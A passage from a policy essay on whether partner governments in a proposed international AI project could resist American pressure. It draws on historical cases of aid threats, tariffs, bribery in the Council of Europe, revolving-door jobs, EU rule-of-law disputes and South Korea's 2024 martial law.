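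Yemen's stance on the crisis angered Saudi Arabia. In the autumn, before the vote, the Saudi government withdrew the privileges that had let Yemenis work there freely, and hundreds of thousands had to go home. Yemen still voted no, and the United States cut its aid, as Kuziemko and Werker note. The resolution passed with three votes to spare, so punishing Yemen gained the United States nothing in that vote, but it showed later members that they could lose aid if they refused.

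Threats are harder to study than rewards. If a government votes yes because it fears losing its aid, the aid stays the same, and researchers can't see that anything happened. The two Council studies therefore probably miss some of the pressure on members, particularly those that already received a lot of American money.

### The Iraq resolution that never came to a vote

Twelve years later the United States wanted the Council's support for invading Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, found that Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March 2003. President Bush agreed to seek a new resolution mainly to help Blair. Britain, Spain and the United States sponsored it, with Bulgaria's support. France, Germany, Russia, China and Syria opposed it or wanted the weapons inspections to continue. MEED's *Debate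 on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* listed the six undecided members as Chile, Mexico, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea and Pakistan. The sponsors needed five of these six to reach nine votes.

All six were poorer than the United States and wanted something from it. Mexico sent nearly nine tenths of its exports there. Chile had negotiated a free trade agreement that the US Congress had not yet approved. On 22 February, at his ranch in Texas, Bush discussed the six countries with the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar. According to a translation of the Spanish record in Salon (2007), Bush said that a "negative attitude" from Chile could endanger the trade agreement, and that Angola could lose development money if its president was not supportive.

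Bush said this to Aznar, and the record does not show whether anyone passed it on. Kuziemko and Werker also cite a press account of "promises of rich rewards" for elected members. Dreher and colleagues report that World Bank lending to Guinea rose by $145 million in 2001, the year it won its seat, but that was before the Iraq vote became an issue.

The pressure did not produce five votes. Chile's foreign minister, Soledad Alvear, said publicly that her country could not support the draft as it stood. The six arranged to meet on 14 March to seek a common position, which would have made it harder to punish any one of them alone. Chile proposed a compromise that kept some of the British tests of Iraqi cooperation but dropped the demand that Saddam Hussein make a public statement. The Iraq Inquiry records that one member complained that its attempt to bridge the two sides had been rejected within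 half an hour. On 17 March Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, reported that the undecided members were "only slightly more positive".

Greenstock announced the same day that the sponsors would not pursue a vote, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Withdrawal of Spain-UK-US Resolution on Iraq, March 17* (2003). According to the Iraq Inquiry, the sponsors had agreed to tell reporters that the resolution had no prospects and to blame France heavily. France had threatened a veto, but the sponsors had hoped to claim a moral majority even if France used it, and they did not have one. A recorded defeat would have been worse for them than no vote. The Inquiry concluded that diplomatic options remained, and that the American government was unwilling to give inspections or Blair's diplomacy more time.

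American and British forces invaded within three days. In *The Transcript that Reveals Impeachable Offenses by President Bush*, the historian Juan Cole uses the Texas conversation to argue that Bush always meant to ignore an unfavourable result at the Council. The undecided members had resisted capture, but they were too weak to stop the war. To do better, an AI treaty would have to ensure that its overseers' refusal had physical or legal effect.

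The threat against Chile also had few consequences. The two countries signed their trade agreement in June 2003, Congress approved it in July, and it took effect the following January. American exporters and members of Congress wanted the agreement for their own reasons, and cancelling it would have hurt them as well. Chile and Mexico also had voters who strongly opposed the war, so saying yes would have damaged their leaders politically.

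Most of the eight proposed AI partners had no vote in 2003, but all had to take a position on the war. Britain and Australia sent troops to the invasion. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands supported it politically. Canada and New Zealand stayed out. Germany opposed the invasion from its seat on the Council but let American forces use their German bases throughout the war, much as it let them use Ramstein in 2026.

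### Who agreed to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court?

The United States used its influence on a much larger scale between 2002 and 2006. The International Criminal Court, founded in July 2002, tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States never joined, and feared that the court would prosecute its soldiers and officials for what they did in member countries. It asked governments around the world to promise not to hand Americans over to the court without US consent.

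These non-surrender agreements resemble the consent that an American government might seek from AI partners. The United States asked countries to exempt its citizens from a check that most of them had just agreed to create. Congress added a threat by prohibiting military aid to members of the court that did not sign, and the Bush administration cut it off on 1 July 2003. A later law also withheld some economic aid.

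The Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007) records that in May 2005 Angola became the hundredth government to sign an Article 98 agreement. But Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (2003) found that most of the agreements signed by June 2003 had not been ratified and so were not in force. By October 2005, 49 of the court's 99 members had refused to sign, according to a count by the advocacy group Citizens for Global Solutions, reprinted on the blog The Filipino Mind (2005).

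Human Rights Watch (2003) reported that the United States had withheld military assistance from 35 democracies for refusing, among them Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. These three states feared Russia, were about to join NATO and needed American support, but they still refused, which is evidence that dependence does not always lead to consent. They were also about to join the European Union, whose members had all refused, so they had other powerful allies whose opinion mattered. Romania, which was in a similar position but further from joining the EU, signed in August 2002.

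Twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries also faced cuts. In the last year before the cuts, they received only $4.65 million in total for military training in the United States, which paid for 771 officers and officials. At least $42.6 million in economic aid was also at stake in 2004, including $11.4 million for Mexico. Mexico still joined the court in October 2005, and a government spokesman promised to support it "whatever the cost". In *Defendiendo la integridad del Estatuto de Roma*, Bruno Stagno Ugarte describes repeated American pressure on Costa Rica, which also kept to its treaty.

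The punishment soon hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with a generation of Latin American officers, who might train in China, Russia or Venezuela instead. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said sanctioning important military partners might be "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot". In October 2006 Bush waived the training restrictions for 21 countries, and Congress ended that part of the ban. In November he waived limits on economic aid for 14. The governments that had held out for three years got much of their aid back without signing.

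In this campaign, the United States asked almost every country to sign, so researchers could compare those that signed with those that refused and see which ones Washington punished.

*Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Kelley, 2007) found that American power and the threat of military sanctions explain only some of the signatures. Many refusers defended the court as morally valuable. States with a strong rule of law stressed that they had to keep the commitment they had made. Kelley concludes that treaties can change what governments do, as well as attract governments that would have behaved that way anyway. Officials' public statements may hide other motives, but a government's appeal to principle is more believable when refusing means losing aid.

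Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton (2010) give more weight to power in *Dynamics of Influence in International Politics*. They found that a country's relative strength and its dependence on the United States influenced its decision, while alliances and security ties mattered less than earlier scholars thought. The two studies are compatible, because dependence can make a government more likely to give in, while an existing commitment can give it a reason and an excuse to refuse.

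The finding about alliances is only partly reassuring, because the law exempted NATO members and a list of other major allies, which together included all eight proposed AI partners. Like the rest of the EU, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands refused to sign, but they did not risk the military aid that the Baltic states lost. Congress had apparently decided that hurting close allies would harm the United States too much, but a later Congress or president could decide differently.

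The case suggests that an AI treaty should contain specific prohibitions. The court's members could tell both Americans and their own voters that their treaty already forbade what Washington wanted. An AI treaty that prohibited, for example, training a model to obey one leader above the law would give partners a similar justification for refusing. A general right to vote on major decisions would not, because every vote would then look like a choice for or against the United States.

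The United States later sanctioned the court itself, through an executive order of 6 February 2025 listed in the ICC Forum's *Background Materials*. Jonah Ekwere's *U.S. Sanctions Against the ICC* notes reports that the sanctions interrupted the court's banking and routine services. An international office set up to inspect an AI project could be vulnerable in the same way if it used American banks, software or cloud computing.

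### Tariffs on rich allies

The American government has other ways to pressure allies that do not need aid. Since President Trump returned to office in 2025, it has used tariffs against all eight proposed partners. Trump has tied some of these tariffs to matters that have little to do with trade. The allies have given in to some demands and resisted others.

Canada quickly gave up its digital services tax to restart trade talks with the United States, but the talks lasted only a few more months. The tax was a 3 percent levy on the Canadian revenue of large technology companies, most of them American, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. The talks resumed, but Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent on 1 August and broke off talks again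 in October, this time over a television advertisement.

Japan and South Korea conceded much larger sums. Trump had threatened both with tariffs of 25 percent and settled for 15. In return Japan promised to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States. Under a memorandum of September 2025, the American president chooses the projects after consultation, and Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. Japan may decline, but the United States may then raise its tariffs. A partner country's vote under an AI treaty could carry a similar penalty for refusal, even if the treaty never mentioned it.

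South Korea promised $350 billion but argued for three months about how to pay. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, warned that handing over so much cash without safeguards could cause a financial crisis like the one in 1997. The final terms limited the cash portion to $200 billion, with at most $20 billion due in any year, and assigned the other $150 billion to shipbuilding. South Korea also promised that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. In January 2026 Trump threatened to restore the 25 percent tariff because the Korean legislature had not yet approved the investment plan.

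Tariffs could cost a country such as Japan more than it stood to earn from the AI project. The United States imported about $148 billion of Japanese goods in 2024. Raising the tariff on that trade from 15 to 25 percent would add about $15 billion a year in duties, and Japanese exporters would bear some of the cost. The dividend in the earlier illustration was $9.4 billion. Even if a treaty protected dividends during a halt, a government would still be exposed to a larger loss outside the project.

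The European Union conceded money and market access but kept its main digital laws. In a joint statement of August 2025, it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most goods, agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial products, and said that European companies were expected to invest $600 billion in the United States, although it cannot order them to do so. Four days later, Trump threatened further tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered unfair to American firms. The European Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September and X €120 million in December. Britain kept its digital services tax in the trade deal it reached in May 2025.

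### Chips and AI as inducements

Access to American chips was part of these negotiations. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies, including all eight proposed partners, buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most of it took effect, and preferred to bargain with individual governments. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 offered American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and urged allies to adopt American export controls.

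The August statement with the EU shows what such a bargain can look like. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States. Washington would try to make the exports easier once the requirements were in place. This is weak evidence of pressure, because the EU had its own reasons for keeping chips out of the wrong hands. Trump gave clearer evidence four days later, when he threatened export restrictions on American chips as well as tariffs. A dispute about taxing advertising could therefore affect a country's supply of computing power.

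Technology agreements can be used in this way too. Britain signed a partnership with the United States on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. In December American officials suspended work on it, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's position in wider trade talks, including on food standards and the digital tax.

An AI project could reduce this vulnerability by placing half of its computing power in partner countries, as MacAskill proposes. But the partners would still need replacement chips and software updates for the data centres, and they would want each new model. If these supplies were threatened, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return, and South Korea could do the same with memory chips, but New Zealand has no similar leverage.

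### When the allies held firm

Some of the same governments refused Trump on questions they considered more important than money. When Canada announced in July 2025 that it planned to recognise a Palestinian state, Trump wrote that this would make a trade deal very hard. Canada recognised Palestine in September anyway, together with Britain and Australia. Japan decided against recognition for the time being, and Japanese newspapers attributed this partly to its relations with Washington. Recognition was mostly symbolic, and the United States did not need these countries' consent, so defying Trump here was easier than blocking an AI system he wanted would be.

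The Greenland dispute was a harder test. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, that would last until Denmark agreed to sell the island. All eight had sent soldiers there to show support. They issued a joint statement backing Denmark, the European Parliament stopped work on approving the trade deal, and the EU considered retaliating against €93 billion of American exports. Share prices also fell. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January after meeting NATO's secretary general, and Denmark kept Greenland.

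The Europeans succeeded partly because they acted together and could hurt the American economy, which the six undecided Council members could not do. They also had an unusually strong motive, since the alternative was to let an ally take territory from one of them. An unlawful use of AI against Americans would threaten them less directly, and they might not agree that it had happened.

American institutions also limited the pressure. American importers and several states challenged many of Trump's tariffs, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used did not authorise them, though he imposed new ones under another law the same day. Some allies had already made concessions to reduce the tariffs without waiting for a ruling. In the situation the AI veto is meant for, a president might be ignoring the courts, so the partners could not count on a court ruling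 to end the tariffs.

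## How do personal ties and private rewards weaken overseers?

Tariffs and aid put pressure on a whole government, but only a few people decide how it votes, and it may be cheaper to win them over individually. The crudest way is a bribe. An official might also go easy on a government or company that could offer a job later, or trust its people because they share a background and social circle.

Bribery, the exchange of money or favours for an official act, is a crime in all the countries that would found the AI project. The prospect of a future job can influence officials without any such deal. Officials who have watched colleagues move to well-paid posts can guess which decisions would spoil their own chances, and taking such a post is usually legal.

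The legal scholar James Kwak called the influence of shared identity and status "cultural capture", in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book on regulatory capture. He wanted to explain why American financial regulators had accepted so much of the banks' worldview before the 2008 crisis, which self-interest did not seem to explain fully. He argued that regulators lean towards people they see as members of their own group, people of higher social or intellectual standing, and people they know. The effect should be strongest on technical questions where the evidence is unclear, because a regulator then has to decide whom to believe. Kwak accepted that this is hard to prove, since a regulator who adopts an industry's view may simply have heard good arguments for it.

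An overseer can admire someone without breaking any rule. For example, the trust in the Americans that Hymans attributes to Churchill would not have appeared on any declaration of interests.

### How Azerbaijan made friends in Strasbourg

The best-documented case of private rewards for foreign overseers involves the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), the body for which Dick Marty investigated the CIA's prisons. Its members are national legislators, who at the time came from 47 countries. They cannot make laws, but they check whether member states keep the promises on democracy and human rights that those states made when they joined. Azerbaijan, an autocracy with a growing oil income, joined in 2001 and so had its own delegates in the body that was checking it, as the United States would in the AI project.

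In May 2012 the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a think tank in Berlin, accused Azerbaijan of buying support in the Assembly. Its December 2016 follow-up, *The European Swamp (Caviar Diplomacy Part 2)*, quotes Azerbaijani sources who said the country invited at least 30 to 40 members in a normal year and gave them silk carpets, gold, caviar and money. The early gifts tested how guests would react, and those who reacted well might later get contracts worth far more.

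The Assembly later appointed a panel of three former judges, the Independent Investigation Body (2018), and Michael McNamara, an Irish member, told it about one such approach. Soon after McNamara joined in 2011, Stef Goris, a former Belgian member, suggested over lunch that he see Azerbaijan for himself, with business-class tickets and good hotels. When McNamara asked about political prisoners, Goris dropped the subject and never contacted him again. Goris denied that this was lobbying, but the panel believed McNamara.

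Azerbaijan also offered work to people leaving the Assembly. An Azerbaijani lobbying organisation hired Göran Lindblad, a Swedish member who had supported Azerbaijan in its territorial conflict with Armenia, at about the time his term ended in 2010. The recruiter had once worked in the Assembly's secretariat and knew his views. The panel noticed that other former members who became lobbyists for Azerbaijan had also supported it while in office, and concluded that the recruitment was deliberate. The panel did not show that any of them had voted in the hope of a job. But members still in office could see who was getting work, and former members could enter the building freely with honorary badges.

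### The vote on political prisoners

In 2009 the Assembly's legal committee appointed Christoph Strässer, a German Social Democrat, to report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan never let him visit in that role, but it admitted Pedro Agramunt of Spain and Joseph Debono Grech of Malta, who were writing a broader report on the country for another committee.

Strässer first had to defend his definition of a political prisoner. In October 2012 Azerbaijan's supporters proposed an amendment that would have left the definition entirely to the European Court of Human Rights and so stopped the Assembly from judging cases itself. The vote was tied at 89 to 89, so the amendment failed, and the definition then passed by 100 votes to 64. On 23 January 2013 members rejected his report on Azerbaijan by 125 votes to 79. They approved Agramunt and Debono Grech's report by 196 to 13. Agramunt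 told them there was apparently only one political prisoner left.

Attendance made a large difference. Counting abstentions, 176 members took part in the October vote on the definition and 224 in the January vote, which ESI calls the best-attended vote on a human rights resolution in the Assembly's history. Strässer's side lost 21 votes between the two, and his opponents gained 61. The votes are not strictly comparable, because some members may have accepted his definition but disliked how he applied it.

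### The payments to Luca Volontè

Luca Volontè, an Italian Christian Democrat, led the Assembly's largest political group, the European People's Party (EPP). Italian investigators obtained his emails and bank records, and the panel later examined the investigators' files. In December 2012 Volontè advised Muslum Mammadov, a lobbyist for Azerbaijan, on which "friends" should speak in the debate. Two days later €100,000 reached Volontè's foundation through a British shell company. Six days after the vote, he wrote to Elkhan Suleymanov, an Azerbaijani member of the Assembly, "So you have forgotten me after your victory". By the end of 2014 he had received €2.39 million in 21 transfers. Volontè said on Italian television that the money was payment for consultancy under a ten-year contract worth €1 million a year.

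A judge dismissed the corruption charge in January 2017 on the grounds that Italian legislators' immunity also covered their work in Strasbourg, but Italy's highest court overturned the decision (Blitz Quotidiano, *Tangenti dall'Azerbaijan, per Luca Volonté non vale immunità*). On 11 January 2021 a court in Milan sentenced Volontè, Suleymanov and Mammadov to four years in prison each. The conviction covered only about €500,000, and the judges acquitted all three over the remaining €1.8 million or more (Mazzoleni, 2021, *Condanna di 4 anni all’ex deputato Luca Volontè*). The smaller sum matches the three transfers Volontè received between December 2012 and March 2013, around the time of the vote.

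Volontè was convicted, but in May 2022 an appeal court found that the time limit for prosecuting him had run out. The highest court confirmed this a year later, so he has no final conviction for taking the money.

### How a few people could move a large assembly

Payments to one man cannot explain a margin of 46 votes, because reversing the result would have required 24 of Strässer's opponents to switch sides. Many opponents had other reasons for their vote. All 18 Russian and all 10 Turkish members sided with Azerbaijan, according to ESI, and both countries had political reasons to do so. Without them, Strässer would still have lost by 97 to 79. Some members thought he was biased or complained that he had relied on campaign groups for evidence, although he had little choice without a visa. The panel concluded that several factors had defeated the report and that both camps had lobbied hard.

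A group leader can influence many votes. Thierry Mariani, a French member, told the panel that he had simply followed the EPP's line. Volodymyr Ariev, who had just arrived from Ukraine, said that Volontè had advised him to oppose Strässer's report, but that he read it, thought it raised important matters, and abstained. Most members probably knew little about Azerbaijan and had no strong reason to learn more, so they relied on colleagues who seemed to know.

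Leaders also controlled many appointments. The political groups chose the members of the committee that monitored countries, and the rules for choosing who wrote reports were vague enough for a candidate to appear at the last moment. The committee voted in secret, in a room that could be so crowded that staff had trouble counting the votes. The panel preferred open voting but wanted safeguards, because three witnesses had said that governments used recorded votes to pressure members. An AI project would have the same difficulty, because open votes would let the partners' own citizens see who gave in but would also let Washington see whom to punish.

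### Why outsiders exposed it

People inside the Assembly had known for years that something was wrong. Presenting the response to the panel's findings in April 2018, Petra De Sutter, a Belgian member, said that only a few colleagues had been "rotten apples", but "many knew and kept silent", according to the debate record, PACE's *Sixteenth sitting* (2018). Staff had no safe way to report a suspicion, and the person they would normally tell might be involved. The day after ESI published its first report, the secretary of the EPP group wrote to the group's president, Volontè, that the Azerbaijani lobby was getting out of hand. Volontè replied that he was surprised and saddened but that there was no proof. ESI found that he had been in Baku the month before to negotiate what services he could offer.

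National governments had little reason to step in, since the Assembly's reports had no consequences for them. Officials told ESI's staff that of course Azerbaijan was corrupt and the Council of Europe useless. The think tank and the journalists had no seats, friendships or diplomatic relations to protect, but their first report changed little because it relied on unnamed sources. The Assembly agreed to an independent inquiry only in January 2017, after Italian television and ESI had publicised evidence from the prosecutors' files. An AI project would be much harder for outsiders to investigate, because most of its records would be secret.

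### What the 2018 investigation could and could not prove

The panel could summon witnesses and ask for documents, but it could not search offices or examine phones and computers. Several important witnesses, including Agramunt and Volontè, never testified.

The panel still found that Agramunt had shown a confidential draft on Azerbaijan to Samad Seyidov, the head of the Azerbaijani delegation, and had apparently accepted his changes. It also found that Tadeusz Iwiński of Poland and Agustín Conde of Spain, who later wrote reports on Azerbaijan, had submitted a statement that Goris wrote for them, and that five former members, including Goris and Lindblad, had broken the rules by lobbying. The panel saw substantial grounds to believe that Volontè had engaged in corrupt activity, and had strong suspicions that corruption had played a part in Agramunt's rise to the presidency of the EPP group.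 Ariev testified that the head of the Azerbaijani state oil company's Ukrainian branch had offered him "any assistance needed" if he supported Agramunt.

The panel could not confirm other allegations, including that lobbyists had handed out envelopes of cash and that Suleymanov controlled a fund of €30 million. It found no evidence of wrongdoing by Debono Grech. It thought most of the gifts were ordinary courtesies and could not link any of them to a particular act, which makes the caviar less important than ESI had suggested. It also could not establish that everyone who worked for Azerbaijan's cause belonged to a single organised structure. Friendships, party loyalty, paid lobbying and sincere sympathy for Azerbaijan could have produced much the same votes without one.

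### Sanctions, and Azerbaijan's departure

The Assembly banned 13 former members from the Council of Europe for life and restricted four who were still serving, according to ESI's overview of the affair, *Caviar Diplomacy*. It also tightened its code of conduct. National authorities were less consistent. Belgian prosecutors suspended their investigation for lack of evidence, and Spain took no action against its three former members. In July 2025, a Munich court gave Eduard Lintner, a former member who had received millions from Azerbaijan, a nine-month suspended sentence for bribing elected officials.

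The Assembly later became more willing to criticise Azerbaijan. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, describes a severe report on the country's political prisoners in early 2020, seven years after Strässer's defeat. The legal committee endorsed the report. In January 2024 the Assembly refused to accept the Azerbaijani delegation's credentials by 76 votes to 10, though Strässer had won more than 76 votes when he lost.

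By then Azerbaijan no longer seemed to care much about the Assembly's approval. It barred the members who had voted against it from entering the country. When the Assembly passed another resolution in June 2026, Seyidov called it a piece of paper with no significance (APA, *Samad Seyidov*, 2026). The Assembly had recovered its independence from Azerbaijan but lost most of its influence there. Azerbaijan remains in the Council of Europe, and in July the two sides discussed restoring cooperation on legal matters (Azadlıq Radiosu, *Bakıya Avropa Şurasından gələn var*).

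### What the United States can offer openly

Azerbaijan, a weak state, had little except money to offer European politicians for their silence. It had to pay them through shell companies because open payments would have caused a scandal, and this left bank records for prosecutors to find. The United States can openly offer meetings at the White House, secret intelligence, a part in important decisions and the respect of other leaders. These rewards are normal between allies, and many make an overseer better informed. Even if they had made a minister unwilling to ask hard questions, an investigator would find no crime.

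Prime ministers and their senior advisers would make the main decisions in an AI project, and journalists and opponents watch them far more closely than they watch legislators visiting Strasbourg. That scrutiny probably makes them harder to bribe, but it would do little against the kind of influence Kwak described. Few ministers understand how an AI system works, so they would often have to choose which experts to trust, and many of the most respected experts would be working for the project.

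### Allied politicians in American AI companies

Several senior British politicians have gone to work for American technology companies that build AI. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister until 2015, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2018 and ran its relations with governments until 2025. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, to lead its programme for helping governments build data centres and adopt its products. Both had been out of office for more than two years, so neither needed official advice on these jobs.

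As prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up a government institute to test companies' models. In October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office and while still a member of Parliament, he became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then reviewed former ministers' jobs, warned that people could reasonably think the roles gave the companies unfair access and influence in the British government. It could not stop him from taking the jobs, but it advised him not to lobby the government for the companies or help them bid for its contracts until July 2026, two years after he left office, and never to use privileged information. The committee did not accuse him of having favoured either company as prime minister, and Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

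Philipp Amthor, a member of the German parliament, wrote to the economics minister in 2018 on behalf of Augustus Intelligence, an American AI start-up, and later received share options. *Der Spiegel* revealed this in 2020, and Amthor called it a mistake and stopped working for the company.

None of these cases shows that an allied government changed a decision about AI, but they do show that a minister who deals with American AI companies today could reasonably expect a job offer from one of them later. In an AI project, that minister might have to vote on which company builds the system or whether that company may release a model.

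A tie to an American company is also different from a tie to the American government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A former minister from an allied country who worked at Anthropic might have been more inclined to resist the White House than to please it. The watchdog's advice to Sunak covered companies gaining influence in London, but did not address whether such jobs could make Britain more deferential to Washington. The two kinds of influence would be harder to separate if one company built the AI for the American government, because a partner country that blocked the government's plans would also cost the company money.

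### Careers that depend on Washington

The American government can also influence careers. NATO's members choose their secretary general by consensus, so a European politician who wants the post needs American approval. Mark Rutte, who took it in 2024, had been prime minister of the Netherlands for almost fourteen years. A later Dutch prime minister who wanted the job would know that Washington could block it, though this does not mean that Rutte changed any decision to get it.

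The closest ties are among people the public seldom hears about. The National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, post staff to each other's headquarters. Americans and Australians work together at Pine Gap, a satellite ground station in central Australia. An American commands the joint air defence of North America, with a Canadian as deputy. Allied officers who do well in such posts gain access, friends and a reputation that help them at home, and they could lose all three if the Americans stopped trusting them.

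In 2013 the *Guardian* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years. According to one British document, GCHQ "must pull its weight and be seen to pull its weight". The payments were between governments, for shared work, and enriched nobody personally, but they gave GCHQ's managers a reason to worry about how the Americans saw them.

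It is hard to say how much such ties affect decisions. They may help explain why some European services assisted the CIA's secret prisons without telling their political leaders. But Britain and Canada, which have some of the closest intelligence ties to the United States, both restricted the use of their intelligence against suspected drug boats. Officers who work inside American agencies may also be the first foreigners to notice an abuse. Whether they report it could depend on who decides their next posting and whether they are allowed to tell anyone at home outside their own service.

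## What if partner governments turn illiberal?

A partner government might approve American misuse of AI even if nobody had bribed, threatened or befriended its leaders. Those leaders might be weakening their own courts and harassing their opponents, and see nothing wrong with an American president using AI to do the same. Or they might dislike the president's actions but let them pass so that Washington would overlook their own conduct.

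A government that shares the president's aims has not been captured, but one that stays silent in exchange for American silence has accepted something close to a side payment. Guaranteed dividends and protection from tariffs would not help in either case, because neither government is going along out of fear.

The European Union has the most experience with this problem. Its members have a formal right to act against a government that abandons democracy, but for eight years two governments accused of abandoning it promised to protect each other.

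### How Hungary and Poland shielded each other

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party governed Hungary from 2010, and the Law and Justice party governed Poland from 2015. Both tightened their control over the courts and public broadcasters. Under Article 7 of the EU's founding treaty, the other members could respond in three steps. First, government ministers, meeting in the Council, can find a "clear risk" of a serious breach of EU values if four fifths of the members agree, but this leads only to recommendations. National leaders can then find a serious and persistent breach if every member except the accused agrees. Finally, the ministers can, by a large majority, suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote.

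The unanimity rule protects a dissenting government from a hostile majority, which matters because a suspended country must still obey EU law. But only the accused government loses its vote, so the rule fails when two governments are at fault and each can veto action against the other. Orbán said in January 2016 that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland. The European Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018. The Polish government then said it would vote against any sanctions on Hungary. The two governments later quarrelled over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but neither supported sanctions on the other.

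These promises do not explain why the Hungarian case stalled at the first step, which needed only a four-fifths majority, or 21 of the other 26 members. Ministers held hearings but never voted, because they lacked that majority, according to Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt*. Poland could not have blocked that vote by itself. Several governments with no illiberal plans must have preferred not to act against Hungary, perhaps because they needed its vote on other matters or saw no point in starting a process that Poland would end.

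### Withholding money, and waiting for elections

The EU had more success withholding money, partly because this took fewer votes. A regulation adopted in December 2020 lets the Council suspend payments to a member when failures in the rule of law threaten the EU budget. A suspension needs the support of 15 of the 27 members, representing 65 percent of the population. Hungary and Poland tried to stop the regulation by blocking the EU's seven-year budget, but relented when the other leaders agreed to delay using it until the EU's highest court had ruled on the regulation.

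In December 2022 the Council froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary over corruption in public contracts. 444's *Visszavonták a magyar feltételességi eljárást* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed suspending 65 percent of three spending programmes and the governments reduced this to 55 percent. Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine at the time and dropped its objection as part of the same deal. A year later the Commission released €10.2 billion of other funds the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on judicial reform, but many members of Parliament were suspicious of the timing.

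Voters then removed both governments. In Poland, a coalition led by Donald Tusk won a majority in October 2023. The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, although a president allied with Law and Justice was still blocking many of the promised court reforms. Hungary had lost Poland's protection but soon gained that of Robert Fico, who had just returned to power in Slovakia. He said in January 2024 that he would not let the EU punish Hungary for defending its sovereignty, and under the unanimity rule his vote alone could prevent it.

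Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2026 (Botsford, *Hungary's 'second return to Europe' is a boost for EU project*, 2026). The new government ended Orbán's practice of ruling by decree, amended more than 100 laws, and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. In October the Council released the €4.2 billion still frozen under the 2020 regulation (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026).

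RTÉ's *Why EU funding was the decisive factor in Hungary's election* attributes Orbán's defeat to the withheld money, and the economy did stagnate after 2022. But Hungarians were also angry about corruption and high prices, and had a credible opposition leader for the first time in years. Even if the money was decisive, Orbán's defeat came more than three years after the freeze.

This method would also be hard to use against the United States. The EU could withhold money from Hungary because Hungary received much more from the EU budget than it paid in. An AI project could do the same to a small partner, but not to the country that supplied most of its money and half of its computing power. The partners would have to withhold chips or chipmaking machines instead.

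### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea, one of the proposed founding members, recently had a president who tried to rule by force. Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, claiming he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". A military decree banned political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under military control. Soldiers landed by helicopter at the National Assembly, and others entered the election commission.

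Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the building. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The constitution obliged Yoon to comply, and he did so at about 4:30 in the morning. The first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote, but a second succeeded a week later. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

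The United States had little part in reversing Yoon's declaration of martial law. American officials said that Yoon had not warned them. They expressed "grave concern", said they expected Korea to follow its own laws, and postponed a meeting on nuclear planning. Korean legislators had voted against martial law before any ally could do much. The Constitutional Court credited their success partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems built to obey the president would have removed the obstacle of reluctant soldiers and police.

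Suppose South Korea had held a seat on an AI board that week, and Washington had asked for emergency approval to use a new model against "domestic enemies". Yoon had just used a similar argument and badly needed foreign support. His representative would probably have voted yes, and might have asked for help finding opposition politicians in return. A representative who disagreed with Yoon could have stalled, but Yoon could have replaced them.

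The danger would have lasted longer than the six hours of martial law. Yoon remained president for another ten days, and the defence ministry confirmed that he still commanded the armed forces. Under MacAskill's plan he would also have had access to the kill switches for the project's data centres, and could have threatened to use them unless the other members recognised his authority. Three acting presidents then governed in turn until June 2025. They would have had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, so South Korea might have been only a weak check on the United States even after Yoon's impeachment.

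### Would Washington support like-minded parties?

The strongest member of the project could try to influence who governs the others. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), which the Trump administration published in December 2025, warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure" through migration, censorship and falling birth rates. It welcomed the growing influence of "patriotic European parties" and listed "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations" among its priorities. It also accused many unstable minority governments in Europe of trampling on democracy to suppress their opponents, and proposed building up the "healthy nations" of Central, Eastern and Southern Europe through trade, arms sales and political collaboration.

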